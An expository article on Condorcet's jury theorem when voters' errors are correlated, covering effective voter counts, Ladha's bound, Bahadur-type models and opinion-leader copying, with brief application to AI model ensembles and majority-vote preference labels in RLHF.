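# Condorcet's jury theorem when voters' errors are correlated

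## Condorcet's theorem and what it assumes

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that decide by majority vote between two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that every member is right more often than wrong, and that the members' votes are independent. Then a majority vote among three people is more likely to be right than one person alone, a vote among five is more likely to be right than a vote among three, and so on, with the chance of a wrong majority approaching zero as the group grows.

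The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the result in 1785 and used it to argue for letting more people take part in decisions. According to *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012), Laplace gave the first formal proof in 1812, and the theorem was then forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. Political theorists now use it to defend the judgement of large electorates. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that the same logic underlies systems that put one question to several AI models and go with the majority answer.

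Condorcet's theorem is mathematically sound, but it assumes that voters err independently. People who vote on the same question have usually seen the same evidence, and AI models that answer it have often learned from the same text, so their errors tend to coincide. Each extra voter then adds less to the majority's accuracy than the theorem implies, and sometimes adds nothing.

### The calculation

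A voter is anyone or anything that gives one of two answers to a question, such as a juror, a citizen, or an AI model. The number of voters, $n$, is odd so that no tie can occur. A voter's competence, $p$, is the probability that the voter answers correctly, averaged over all the problems the group may face. Majority accuracy, $P_n$, is the probability that more than half of the $n$ voters are correct.

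If all voters have the same competence and vote independently, the probability that some particular set of $k$ voters is right and the other $n-k$ are wrong is $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sets. Adding up every case in which the correct voters outnumber the others gives

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

For three voters with $p = 0.7$, exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.441$ and all three with probability $0.7^3 = 0.343$, so $P_3 = 0.784$. Larger groups do better still:

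| Number of voters, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy at $p = 0.7$ | 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.901 | 0.922 |

The theorem's first conclusion is that this rise never reverses. Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove it by adding two voters at a time. Two newcomers can change the result only if the existing group has split as narrowly as possible. They rescue the decision when the correct side was one vote short and both newcomers are right, and they spoil it when the correct side was one vote ahead and both are wrong. Writing $n = 2m+1$ and subtracting the second probability from the first leaves

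$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\, p^{m+1}(1-p)^{m+1}(2p-1),$$

which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half. At $p = 0.7$ the step from one voter to three is worth 0.084, the next 0.053, the one after that 0.037. The formula also covers bad voters. If $p$ is below one half, the last factor turns negative and every addition hurts: eleven voters with $p = 0.3$ reach the right answer only 7.8% of the time.

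The second conclusion is that $P_n$ tends to one as $n$ grows without end. It follows from the law of large numbers, the theorem that the average of many independent trials settles on its expected value. Here the average is the share of voters who are correct, and its expected value is $p$. Each single vote, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, has variance $p(1-p)$. Variances of independent quantities add, so the share of correct votes has variance $p(1-p)/n$. A majority can go wrong only if the share lands at least $p - \tfrac12$ below its expected value, and Chebyshev's inequality, which says that a quantity strays a distance $d$ or more from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by $d^2$, puts a ceiling on how often that happens:

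$$1 - P_n \;\le\; \frac{p(1-p)}{n\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $n$ grows, which completes the proof. The bound is very loose, though. At $p = 0.7$ it is $5.25/n$, which allows an error rate of 48% at $n = 11$, when the true rate is 8%.

The argument uses independence only once, to add the variances of the votes. If votes are correlated, the variance of the share need not shrink to zero as voters are added, and the argument then no longer shows that the majority will be correct in the limit. The accuracy limit, the value that $P_n$ approaches as $n$ grows, may then be less than one.

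### A conclusion too strong to believe

Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that with 100,000 voters, each right with probability 0.51, the theorem implies a majority accuracy of about 0.99999999987. Such a majority would get a factual yes-or-no question wrong about once in eight billion tries. Dietrich and Spiekermann rightly say that this does not survive empirical scrutiny. Since the algebra is right, at least one of the theorem's premises must be wrong.

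The assumption that all voters are equally competent matters for small groups. Take an expert who is right with probability 0.9 and add two independent colleagues who are each right with probability 0.6. The majority is right if the expert is right and at least one colleague agrees ($0.9 \times 0.84 = 0.756$), or if the expert is wrong and both colleagues outvote her ($0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.036$). The total is 0.792, so the expert would have done better alone. The theorem's first conclusion can therefore fail when competence varies. The second conclusion holds more generally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) cites a result by Jacob Paroush that the limit is still one if every voter's competence stays above some fixed level higher than one half. Allowing unequal competence thus does little to avoid the implausible result that a city of voters barely better than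 coin-tossers is nearly infallible, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute that result to the independence assumption.

### Independence given the truth

The theorem assumes that votes are independent given the truth, meaning that once the correct answer is fixed, learning that some voters were right or wrong does not change the probability that the others are right. When the truth is unknown, one vote can still carry information about another. If jurors are competent, hearing that ten of them voted "guilty" should raise anyone's estimate that the eleventh will do the same, because the ten votes are evidence of guilt.

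Dietrich and Spiekermann explain this with a coin whose shape depends on the facts, so that it is biased towards heads if one answer is correct and towards tails if the other is. Each vote is a toss of this coin. An observer who does not know the truth can learn something about the coin's shape from early tosses, and so about later ones. Someone who knows the truth already knows the shape, so they learn nothing about the next toss from earlier ones.

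A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but it doesn't guarantee this kind of independence, because votes can be correlated without any such influence. *Independence Revisited*, a book chapter on this premise of the theorem, argues that the absence of direct interaction between voters is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's example, a government asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and keeps them apart so that none can sway the others. But they have all read the same published figures, and if those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable economists will make the same mistake.

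If a recession is coming and one economist says it is not, the published evidence is more likely to be misleading, so the next economist is more likely to be wrong too. Their errors are correlated even given that a recession is coming, because both economists rely on the same evidence. Anything that influences several votes at once in this way is a common cause, and shared evidence is the most obvious kind.

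(Strategic voting, in which a juror votes against her own judgement because her vote matters only when the others split evenly, is a separate complication, and the results that follow take every vote as sincere.)

### Measuring dependence between two voters

The usual measure is the pairwise correlation, $\rho$, between the events that two voters are correct. For two voters of equal competence, Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, uses the standard definition,

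$$\rho = \frac{\Pr(\text{both correct}) - p^2}{p(1-p)}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the two are right together more often than independent voters would be. The denominator scales the result so that $\rho$ is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are always right or wrong together. Turned round, the definition gives the probability of every outcome for a pair. The figures are for $p = 0.7$:

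| Outcome | Probability | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | $p^2 + \rho p(1-p)$ | 0.49 | 0.532 | 0.70 |
| Only the first correct | $(1-\rho)p(1-p)$ | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Only the second correct | $(1-\rho)p(1-p)$ | 0.21 | 0.168 | 0 |
| Both wrong | $(1-p)^2 + \rho p(1-p)$ | 0.09 | 0.132 | 0.30 |

Each voter is right 70% of the time in all three columns, but the bottom row differs. Even a seemingly mild correlation of $\rho = 0.2$ makes the two voters err together nearly 50% more often than if they were independent. If the first voter is wrong, the second is wrong with probability 0.44 instead of 0.30.

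For two voters, the competence $p$ and the pairwise correlation $\rho$ determine the probability of every voting pattern. Kaniovski shows that with three or more voters, infinitely many distributions of votes generally fit the same $p$ and $\rho$, and majority accuracy can differ between them. In the 1990s, Krishna Ladha studied how much correlation majority voting can tolerate when only these two numbers are known.

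### Slower, or never

Correlation can do two quite different kinds of damage, and an invented pair of juries shows how little $\rho$ reveals about which to expect.

The first jury finds guilt easier to recognise than innocence. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a later handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, describe this kind of asymmetry as typical of yes-or-no decisions. Suppose each juror is right with probability 0.9 when the defendant is guilty and 0.6 when the defendant is innocent, and half of all defendants are guilty. Competence is then 0.75. The jurors vote independently given the truth, but their correct verdicts are correlated across all trials, with $\rho = 0.12$, because one juror being right makes it more likely that the case was an easier one. Eleven of these jurors reach the right majority verdict 88% of the time, compared with 97% for eleven independent jurors whose competence is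 0.75 in every trial. With 101 of the correlated jurors, the figure is 99%. Correlation slows the group's improvement here, but accuracy still approaches 1 as jurors are added, because each juror is more likely right than wrong even in the harder trials.

The second jury recognises guilt and innocence equally well, but all its members hear the same witnesses. In four trials out of five the testimony is sound and each juror is right with probability 0.825. In the remaining fifth it is misleading and each juror is right with probability 0.45. Competence is again 0.75 and $\rho$ is again 0.12. With eleven jurors, majority accuracy is 87%, about the same as before and roughly the best this jury can do. Adding jurors beyond a dozen or so lowers accuracy, to 83% with 101 jurors and towards 80% as the jury grows further, because a very large jury is almost certainly right when the testimony is sound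 and almost certainly wrong when it is misleading.

The two juries have the same competence and pairwise correlation, and with eleven members their results are nearly the same. They differ in whether there are circumstances in which the typical juror is more likely to be wrong than right.

### Majority votes as training data

The same question arises in training AI models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show a rater, a person who labels data, two answers to the same request and record which one the rater judged better as a preference label. They fit a reward model to many such labels so that it can score new answers, then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. In some pipelines an AI model, called a judge, compares the answers instead. If several raters compare the same pair, their votes can be combined into one label by majority. MultiPref,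 a dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses in its experiments, has 10,461 comparisons with four raters each, two with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers, and its official labels are majority votes. Single votes are also common, and one of the datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has only one labeller for most of its comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists, among the standard method's assumptions, that aggregation recovers the true signal when raters disagree. That is close to Condorcet's second conclusion and needs his premises, including that one of the two answers really is better, whatever the raters say.

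## What pairwise correlation does to the vote

The proof that large majorities become infallible uses independence only to add up the variances of the votes. Replacing that sum with the correct one for correlated votes shows most of what goes wrong.

### How widely the share of correct votes varies

Write $q$ for $1-p$, so that a single vote, scored 1 or 0 as before, has variance $pq$. The covariance of two votes, the average product of their deviations from their means, is $\Pr(\text{both correct}) - p^2$, and by the definition of $\rho$ this equals $\rho pq$. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. A group of $n$ has $n$ votes and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so the number of correct votes has variance

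$$\sigma^2 = npq + n(n-1)\rho pq.$$

Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the share of correct votes:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{share}) = pq\left[\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right].$$

For independent voters the variance is $pq/n$, which approaches zero as the group grows. For positively correlated voters it falls from $pq$ with one voter toward $\rho pq$ as the group grows. If the correlation differs from pair to pair, the formula still holds with $\rho$ as the average over all pairs.

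With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the standard deviation of the share of correct votes is 0.24 for eleven voters and 0.21 for 101, and it never drops below 0.205. For independent voters, the first two figures would be 0.14 and 0.05. The majority is wrong when the share falls at least 0.2 below its mean of 0.7, so even for an enormous group of these correlated voters, the standard deviation is as large as the drop that produces a wrong majority.

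### The effective number of voters

A convenient way to express the loss is to ask how many independent voters would produce a share that varies equally. Independent voters numbering $n_{\text{eff}}$ would have a variance of $pq/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho},$$

which approaches $1/\rho$ as $n$ grows. Competence has dropped out, so the table applies whatever $p$ is:

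| Number of voters, $n$ | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ | $\rho = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 101 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 |

At $\rho = 0.2$, increasing a group from 11 voters to 101 adds about one effective voter. Groups of human raters and AI judges often have fewer than ten effective voters.

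Putting $n_{\text{eff}}$ into Condorcet's formula does not reliably give the majority's accuracy. The jury that finds guilt easier to recognise than innocence and the jury whose members all hear the same, sometimes misleading, testimony both have $p = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0.12$, so both have an effective number that approaches 8.3 as they grow. Nine independent voters of that competence reach the right majority 95% of the time. Yet the accuracy of the first jury approaches 100% as it grows, while that of the second falls to 80%. The effective number measures how tightly the share of correct votes clusters around its mean. How often that share falls below one half also depends on the shape of its distribution, which the variance does not determine.

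### Ladha's guarantee

A variance does limit how bad things can get. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state a theorem that Krishna Ladha proved in 1992. Let $d = n(p - \tfrac12)$ be the distance between the expected number of correct votes and a tie. If $p$ exceeds one half, then

$$P_n \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2}.$$

The proof uses Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. Let $W$ be the amount by which the number of correct votes falls short of its expected value $np$. It has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If the majority is wrong, fewer than $n/2$ votes are correct, so $W$ is at least $d$. Now pick any number $t \ge 0$. Whenever $W \ge d$, it is also true that $(W+t)^2 \ge (d+t)^2$. A quantity that is never negative reaches a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level, so

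$$\Pr(W \ge d) \;\le\; \frac{E\left[(W+t)^2\right]}{(d+t)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(d+t)^2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, and the right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sigma^2/d$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + d^2)$. The probability of a wrong majority is therefore at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + d^2)$, and subtracting this value from one gives Ladha's bound.

Dividing the top and bottom by $n^2$ shows what the bound depends on:

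$$P_n \;\ge\; \frac{(p-\tfrac12)^2}{(p-\tfrac12)^2 + pq/n_{\text{eff}}}.$$

The legitimate use of the effective number is to give, together with $p$, a lower bound on majority accuracy. For eleven independent voters with $p = 0.7$ the bound is 0.68, which is better than the 0.52 from Chebyshev's inequality but far below the true accuracy of 0.92. With $\rho = 0.2$ the bound is 0.41 for eleven voters and 0.49 for an unlimited number, so at that correlation it cannot guarantee that the group does better than a coin toss, however many voters there are.

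The theorem also covers voters of unequal competence, with $p$ as their average competence and $\sigma^2$ as the sum of the variances and covariances of their votes. The bound depends on nothing else about the votes, so it applies widely but, as Arrhenius and Markström note, is sometimes far too pessimistic.

### How much correlation the guarantee tolerates

When does the bound ensure that a majority is at least as accurate as one of its members? The floor has to reach $p$. Writing $d^2/(\sigma^2 + d^2) \ge p$ and clearing the fraction gives $q d^2 \ge p\sigma^2$. Substituting $d = n(p-\tfrac12)$ and $\sigma^2 = npq[1 + (n-1)\rho]$ and cancelling $nq$ leaves

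$$n\,(p-\tfrac12)^2 \;\ge\; p^2\,[1 + (n-1)\rho],$$

or, solved for the correlation,

$$\rho \;\le\; \frac{n\left(\dfrac{p-\frac12}{p}\right)^2 - 1}{n-1}.$$

As $n$ grows, the right-hand side increases towards $\left((p-\tfrac12)/p\right)^2$. The condition is equivalent to having at least $\left(p/(p-\tfrac12)\right)^2$ effective voters.

Ladha puts his condition in terms of the probability that two voters are both right, a quantity that anyone with a record of past votes can count directly. That probability is $p^2 + \rho pq$, so the two versions should agree, and substituting the largest permitted $\rho$ confirms that they do. After some cancelling, the majority does at least as well as a single voter if

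$$\Pr(\text{both correct}) \;\le\; p - \frac{n}{n-1}\cdot\frac{q\,(p-\tfrac14)}{p}.$$

For a large group with $p = 0.7$, the right-hand side is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 0.45/0.7 = 0.507$. A correlation of 0.0816 gives the same value, since $0.49 + 0.0816 \times 0.21 = 0.507$. The last three columns of the table below are for large groups.

| Competence, $p$ | Effective voters needed | Largest $\rho$ the guarantee allows | Both correct, if independent | Both correct, at that $\rho$ |
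|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 36 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.367 |
| 0.7 | 12.25 | 0.082 | 0.490 | 0.507 |
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 0.141 | 0.640 | 0.663 |

The guarantee tolerates little correlation. Two voters with $p = 0.7$ are both right 49% of the time if they are independent, and the guarantee fails if that figure rises much above 50.7%. It tolerates even less when voters are barely better than chance. The electorate of 100,000 whose members are each right with probability 0.51 is nearly infallible on Condorcet's assumptions, but it would need about 2,600 effective voters for the guarantee to hold. A correlation of 0.001, which few surveys could distinguish from zero, leaves it with 990 and lowers its guaranteed minimum accuracy to 0.28.

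The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Three independent voters with $p = 0.7$ fail it, since three is less than 12.25, but their majority is right with probability 0.784, compared with 0.7 for any one of them. When all the voters follow one opinion leader, however, the large-group threshold is exact.

If the average $\rho$ goes to zero as the group grows, so does $\rho pq$, and the floor rises to one. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, builds a general theory on this idea, showing that a suitable voting rule converges on the correct answer even when voters are significantly correlated, provided that the average covariance becomes small as the population grows.

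The average correlation can be small even when some voters are strongly correlated. Suppose 999 voters live in 111 villages of nine, with a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ between voters in the same village and none between voters in different villages. Each voter is correlated with only 8 of the other 998, so the average correlation is 0.004 and the effective number is 200. As more villages are added, the effective number remains one fifth of the population and grows with it, so Condorcet's limit still holds.

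Simulations in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026) point the same way. The simulated voters have no information of their own. Each repeatedly consults another voter or one of a few leaders who never change their minds, then either copies that opinion or sometimes adopts the opposite one. Every network had 501 voters with an average of about eight contacts, and only the pattern of connections varied. When voters were arranged in a ring and consulted near neighbours, their votes were less correlated than in a randomly wired network, and the majority was right more often. When a few voters had very many contacts, correlation was higher and accuracy lower.

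### A floor, and what stands on it

The guarantee is only a lower bound, and a jury's actual accuracy can be much higher. For the jury that recognises guilt more easily than innocence, $p = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0.12$, so the bound for a very large jury is 0.735, which is below the competence of a single juror. At that competence, the bound falls below a single juror's whenever the correlation exceeds 0.111. This jury's accuracy still approaches one as it grows.

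The gap can be far wider. Suppose that every voter is right on one problem in ten, and that a randomly composed bare majority is right on the other nine. The majority is then always right, but in a large group $p$ is about 0.55 and $\rho$ about 0.09, which puts Ladha's floor at 0.10. The floor is so low because the bound counts deviations of the share in either direction equally, and here nearly all the variance comes from the problems on which everybody is right.

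For large groups with a correlation of at most $(p-\tfrac12)/p$, which is 0.286 at $p = 0.7$, Ladha's lower bound on the majority's accuracy cannot be improved using only $p$ and $\rho$, because some pattern of votes with the same $p$ and $\rho$ has an accuracy as close to the bound as one likes. Under stronger correlation the bound is lower than it needs to be. At $\rho = 1$ a group with $p = 0.7$ is exactly as accurate as one voter, but Ladha's bound is only 0.16. A low bound is a reason to find out more about how the votes are correlated, not evidence that the majority performs badly.

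### Why disagreement in the errors helps

The derivation also holds when $\rho$ is negative. The second term in the variance formula is then negative, so the share varies less than it would for independent voters, and the effective number of voters exceeds the actual number. For example, the share for eleven voters with $\rho = -0.05$ has the same variance as the share for 22 independent voters.

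Correlation affects how often the majority is right by changing how correct votes are distributed across problems. A group of $n$ voters with competence $p$ casts $np$ correct votes per problem on average, and it needs only $(n+1)/2$ of them to decide a problem correctly. Correct votes beyond that number don't change the outcome, and neither do those of a losing minority. Positive correlation bunches correct votes together, so some problems get many more than they need and others get too few. Under negative correlation, one voter's mistake tends to fall where another is right, which spreads the correct votes more evenly.

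Arrhenius and Markström give an extreme case of this, a distribution in which exactly a bare majority of voters is right on every problem and each such majority is equally likely. With three voters, two are always right, so each voter has competence 0.667 and the group never errs. Arrhenius and Markström say that accuracy is perfect here while Ladha's bound falls to zero as $n$ grows. The claim about the bound looks like a slip, because the number of correct votes never varies, so $\sigma^2$ is zero and the bound equals one. The bound falls towards zero (about 0.01 for 101 voters) only if one leaves out the covariances, which here are negative and exactly cancel the variances.

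Variance cannot be negative, so $1 + (n-1)\rho$ cannot be either, and the average correlation $\rho$ can be no lower than $-1/(n-1)$. That is $-0.5$ for three voters and $-0.01$ for 101. Kaniovski explains that three jurors cannot all be perfect opposites, because if one is right exactly when another is wrong, the third cannot be the opposite of both. Even a small negative correlation helps, though, since $-0.005$ among 101 voters doubles their effective number. Arrhenius and Markström raise the possibility of producing negative correlation by choosing jurors who start from different moral foundations, but leave the question open.

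### The same two numbers, different accuracies

Three voters are enough to show exactly what $p$ and $\rho$ leave undetermined. Let $p = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0.2$. Any two of the voters are then both right with probability $0.5625 + 0.2 \times 0.1875 = 0.6$. Let $x$ be the probability that all three are right. A given pair is right without the third with probability $0.6 - x$, and there are three pairs, so majority accuracy is

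$$P_3 = x + 3(0.6 - x) = 1.8 - 2x.$$

The probability that one particular voter alone is right is $x - 0.45$, and the probability that all three are wrong is $0.55 - x$. Neither can be negative, so $x$ must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. As $x$ rises across that range, majority accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the range that Kaniovski reports. Three independent voters would have a majority accuracy of 0.844. A correlation of 0.2 can therefore make this jury more accurate than an independent one or less accurate than a single member, depending on how often all three are right together.

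Even zero correlation does not determine how likely the majority is to be right. For three voters with $p = 0.75$ and $\rho = 0$, Kaniovski finds that this probability can be anywhere from 0.81 to 0.94, because voters can be uncorrelated in every pair and still depend on one another as a group of three.

To get a single figure, one has to assume something about the larger combinations, and Kaniovski proves a theorem for each of two such assumptions. Both theorems concern juries whose members are equally competent and where every pair has the same correlation.

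For the first theorem he borrows a distribution from the statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur. It starts from independent voting and multiplies the probability of each pattern of votes by a correction that depends only on pairs, with every correlation among three or more voters set to zero. Adding up the patterns with a correct majority gives

$$P_n(\rho) = P_n(0) - \rho\, n(n-1)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)\binom{n-2}{\frac{n-1}{2}}(pq)^{\frac{n-1}{2}},$$

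where $P_n(0)$ is Condorcet's figure for independent voters. When $p$ exceeds one half, the subtracted term is positive for positive $\rho$, so correlation always lowers accuracy in this family, and negative correlation always raises it. For the three voters above the result is 0.788.

The second theorem instead uses the distribution closest to independent voting among those with the required $p$ and $\rho$, measured by the sum of squared differences between pattern probabilities. It differs from independent voting by a correction to each pattern's probability, which is the same for a pattern with $t$ correct votes as for one with $t$ wrong votes. The corrections sum to zero over all patterns, so by this symmetry they also sum to zero over the patterns with a correct majority. Accuracy is therefore the same as for independent voters, whatever $\rho$ is, as long as none of the corrected probabilities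 is negative. For the three voters it is again 0.844.

There is no particular reason to expect real juries to have the distribution closest to independence, or to have higher-order correlations of zero. Both assumptions are mathematical conventions for choosing among distributions with the same pairwise correlations. Together, the two theorems show that a measured correlation matrix is not enough, without further assumptions, to determine how much accuracy a correlated group has lost.

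### When a bigger jury does worse

Bahadur's distribution has a feature that Condorcet's independent voters lack: enlarging the jury can hurt. Comparing a jury of $n$ with one of $n-2$, Kaniovski shows that the correlation term can work against the larger jury only while $n < 3/(1-4pq)$. That is 75 voters at $p = 0.6$ and 12 at $p = 0.75$. Below that size the outcome depends on the strength of the correlation, and the bigger jury does worse if

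$$\rho\,(n-1)\left[3 - n(2p-1)^2\right] > 8pq.$$

For the step from one voter to three this reduces to $\rho > 1/3$, at any competence. Three jurors with $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.4$ are right 59% of the time, so any one of them would do better alone. The formula gives these accuracies for larger juries:

| Number of voters, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = 0.6$, independent | 0.600 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.753 |
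| $p = 0.6$, $\rho = 0.2$ | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.566 | 0.533 |
| $p = 0.75$, $\rho = 0.22$ | 0.750 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.777 | 0.780 | none |

In the last row, accuracy falls from three voters to seven and rises at nine, which is the dip and recovery that Kaniovski describes. The entry for eleven voters is "none" because Bahadur's distribution, with the higher terms set to zero, would have to assign some voting patterns a negative probability at that competence and correlation. In general, the distribution permits a positive correlation of at most $2/(n-1)$, which is 0.02 for 101 voters.

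That limit is also a reason to be wary of the middle row. Eleven voters with $p = 0.6$ and $\rho = 0.2$ are exactly at the limit, where the distribution assigns probability zero to six or seven correct votes. The jury can never be right by six votes to five or seven to four, though it can be right by eight to three, and the missing narrow wins explain much of its poor performance. It is hard to think of a real committee that behaves like this. The algebra is correct, but the steep fall probably comes more from the choice of distribution than from correlation itself.

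Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, accept the limit and conclude that the model suits committees better than electorates. They attribute the limit mainly to the assumption that voters are interchangeable, meaning that the probabilities do not change when voters swap places. This cannot be the whole explanation, because voters who are always right or wrong together are interchangeable and have a correlation of 1 at any group size. The voters that Braha and de Aguiar study provide a less extreme case. If they all always copy whomever they consult, and two committed leaders back the right answer while one backs the wrong one, each voter ends up with competence 2/3 and every pair has a correlation of 1/4, however many voters there are. The more likely cause is setting all the higher correlations to zero, which becomes harder to reconcile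 with a fixed $\rho$ as the group grows.

In Kaniovski and Zaigraev's model, competence and correlation change over time. Jurors learn, and as they become more competent they agree more, which holds back their learning. In the baseline case, a jury of three or five always ends up less accurate than one person learning alone, while a jury of seven or more can end up more accurate. Larger juries do better partly because the model caps the correlation at $1/(n-1)$, which is 0.5 for a jury of three and 0.01 for a jury of 101.

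The same is true of Kaniovski's earlier result that enlarging the jury eventually helps, which holds in a family where correlation must shrink as the jury grows. That result doesn't cover the jury with the shared testimony, whose correlation stays at 0.12 however many jurors join.

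## Opinion leaders and voters who copy them

If every voter copies the same person some of the time, the correlation between their votes stays the same however large the group is. Boland, Proschan and Tong (1989), in *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems*, analysed majorities of dependent voters with both juries and machines that work as long as most of their parts do in mind. Theorists have used their opinion-leader model ever since, partly because it is simple enough to solve completely.

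A leader is right with probability $p$. Each voter copies the leader with probability $r$ and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is also right with probability $p$. Voters form these judgements independently and decide independently whether to copy. The leader does not vote, which keeps the formulas short and makes no difference in a large group. Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, suggest that the leader need not be a person and could stand for extreme weather that disturbs every sensor in a network.

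### What copying does to a pair of voters

If the leader is right, a follower is right either by copying or by judging correctly alone, with probability

$$r + (1-r)p = p + rq.$$

If the leader is wrong, only a follower who does not copy can be right, which happens with probability $p(1-r)$. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives $p(p + rq) + q\,p(1-r) = p$. Copying an equally competent leader therefore leaves each voter's competence unchanged, so checking each voter's accuracy separately would not reveal the copying.

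Two followers vote independently once the leader's answer is fixed, so the probability that both are right is

$$p(p+rq)^2 + q\,p^2(1-r)^2 = p^2 + r^2pq.$$

If each follower copies the leader with probability $r$, the correlation between two followers' votes is $\rho = r^2$. The probability is squared because the leader makes two votes correlated only when both voters copy. If followers copy one time in five, the correlation is just 0.04.

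### The break point

Let $C_n(x)$ stand for Condorcet's figure, the majority accuracy of $n$ independent voters who are each right with probability $x$. Followers are independent voters once the leader's answer is fixed, so

$$P_n = p\,C_n(p+rq) + q\,C_n\big(p(1-r)\big).$$

With $p$ above one half, $p + rq$ is too, and a large group is almost certain to be right whenever the leader is. Everything turns on what happens when the leader is wrong. If $p(1-r)$ is above one half, enough followers still think for themselves to outvote the mistake, and the accuracy limit is one. If it is below one half, a large group is almost certain to repeat the mistake, and the limit is $p$. A crowd of moderate size can still do better than its leader, but the advantage disappears as the crowd grows, and a very large one is practically no better than the leader or any single member. The change comes at

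$$r^* = \frac{p - \frac12}{p}.$$

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, credits Kai Spiekermann and Robert Goodin with identifying this threshold. When $p = 0.7$, the threshold is 0.286, and the table gives majority accuracy for copying rates above and below it.

| Number of voters, $n$ | 1 | 3 | 9 | 101 | 1,001 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0$ (independent) | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.901 | >0.999 | >0.999 | 1 |
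| $r = 0.2$ | 0.700 | 0.775 | 0.864 | 0.966 | >0.999 | 1 |
| $r = 0.4$ | 0.700 | 0.754 | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

At $r = 0.4$, followers are right 82% of the time when the leader is right and 42% of the time when the leader is wrong. Nine followers do as well as three independent voters, and no other number of followers does better. Adding more makes the majority less likely to be right when the leader is wrong, and only slightly more likely to be right when the leader is right, because it was already nearly always right in that case.

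The limit jumps from 1 to 0.7, but accuracy in groups of ordinary size does not. With 101 voters, accuracy is 0.86 at $r = 0.28$ and 0.83 at $r = 0.30$, although as the group grows it tends to 1 in the first case and 0.7 in the second. At $r = 0.28$, a group needs more than 50,000 voters to be right 99% of the time, because each member is right only 50.4% of the time when the leader is wrong.

Karge and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of voters. With two possible answers, a group reaches accuracy $P$ whenever

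$$n \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\left[p(1-r)-\frac12\right]^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{1-P}.$$

This number of voters grows with the inverse square of the distance from the break. It does not depend on the leader's competence, so it is sufficient even if the leader is always wrong. It is also cautious, since for $p = 0.7$, $r = 0.2$ and $P = 0.9$ it is 320, while about 110 voters would be enough with a leader who is always wrong.

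When voters are only slightly better than chance, even a little copying stops the majority's accuracy from approaching 1. If each voter is right with probability 0.51, the threshold is $r = 0.0196$, so copying an equally accurate leader 2% of the time lowers the limit of the majority's accuracy from 1 to 0.51.

### Why Ladha's threshold is exact

Since $\rho = r^2$, the correlation between followers at the break is

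$$\rho^* = \left(\frac{p-\frac12}{p}\right)^2,$$

which is 0.082 at $p = 0.7$. It is also the largest correlation at which Ladha's bound ensures that a large majority does at least as well as a single voter. For any correlation above it, the leader model with $r = \sqrt{\rho}$ supplies a group whose majority ends up exactly as accurate as one voter. Someone who knows only $p$ and $\rho$ therefore cannot promise an improvement at any higher correlation, and Ladha's condition cannot be loosened without assuming something more about how the votes depend on one another.

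The agreement arises because Ladha's bound rests on Cantelli's inequality, which is exact when a quantity takes only two values and the lower one is at the threshold. A very large group at the break nearly meets this condition, since its share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to 0.786 when the leader is right and 0.5 when the leader is wrong. The mean is 0.7, the variance is $\rho^* pq = 0.017$, and the bound is exactly 0.7.

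Away from the break, the bound differs from the true limit. At $r = 0.2$, the bound for a large group is 0.826, while the true limit is 1.

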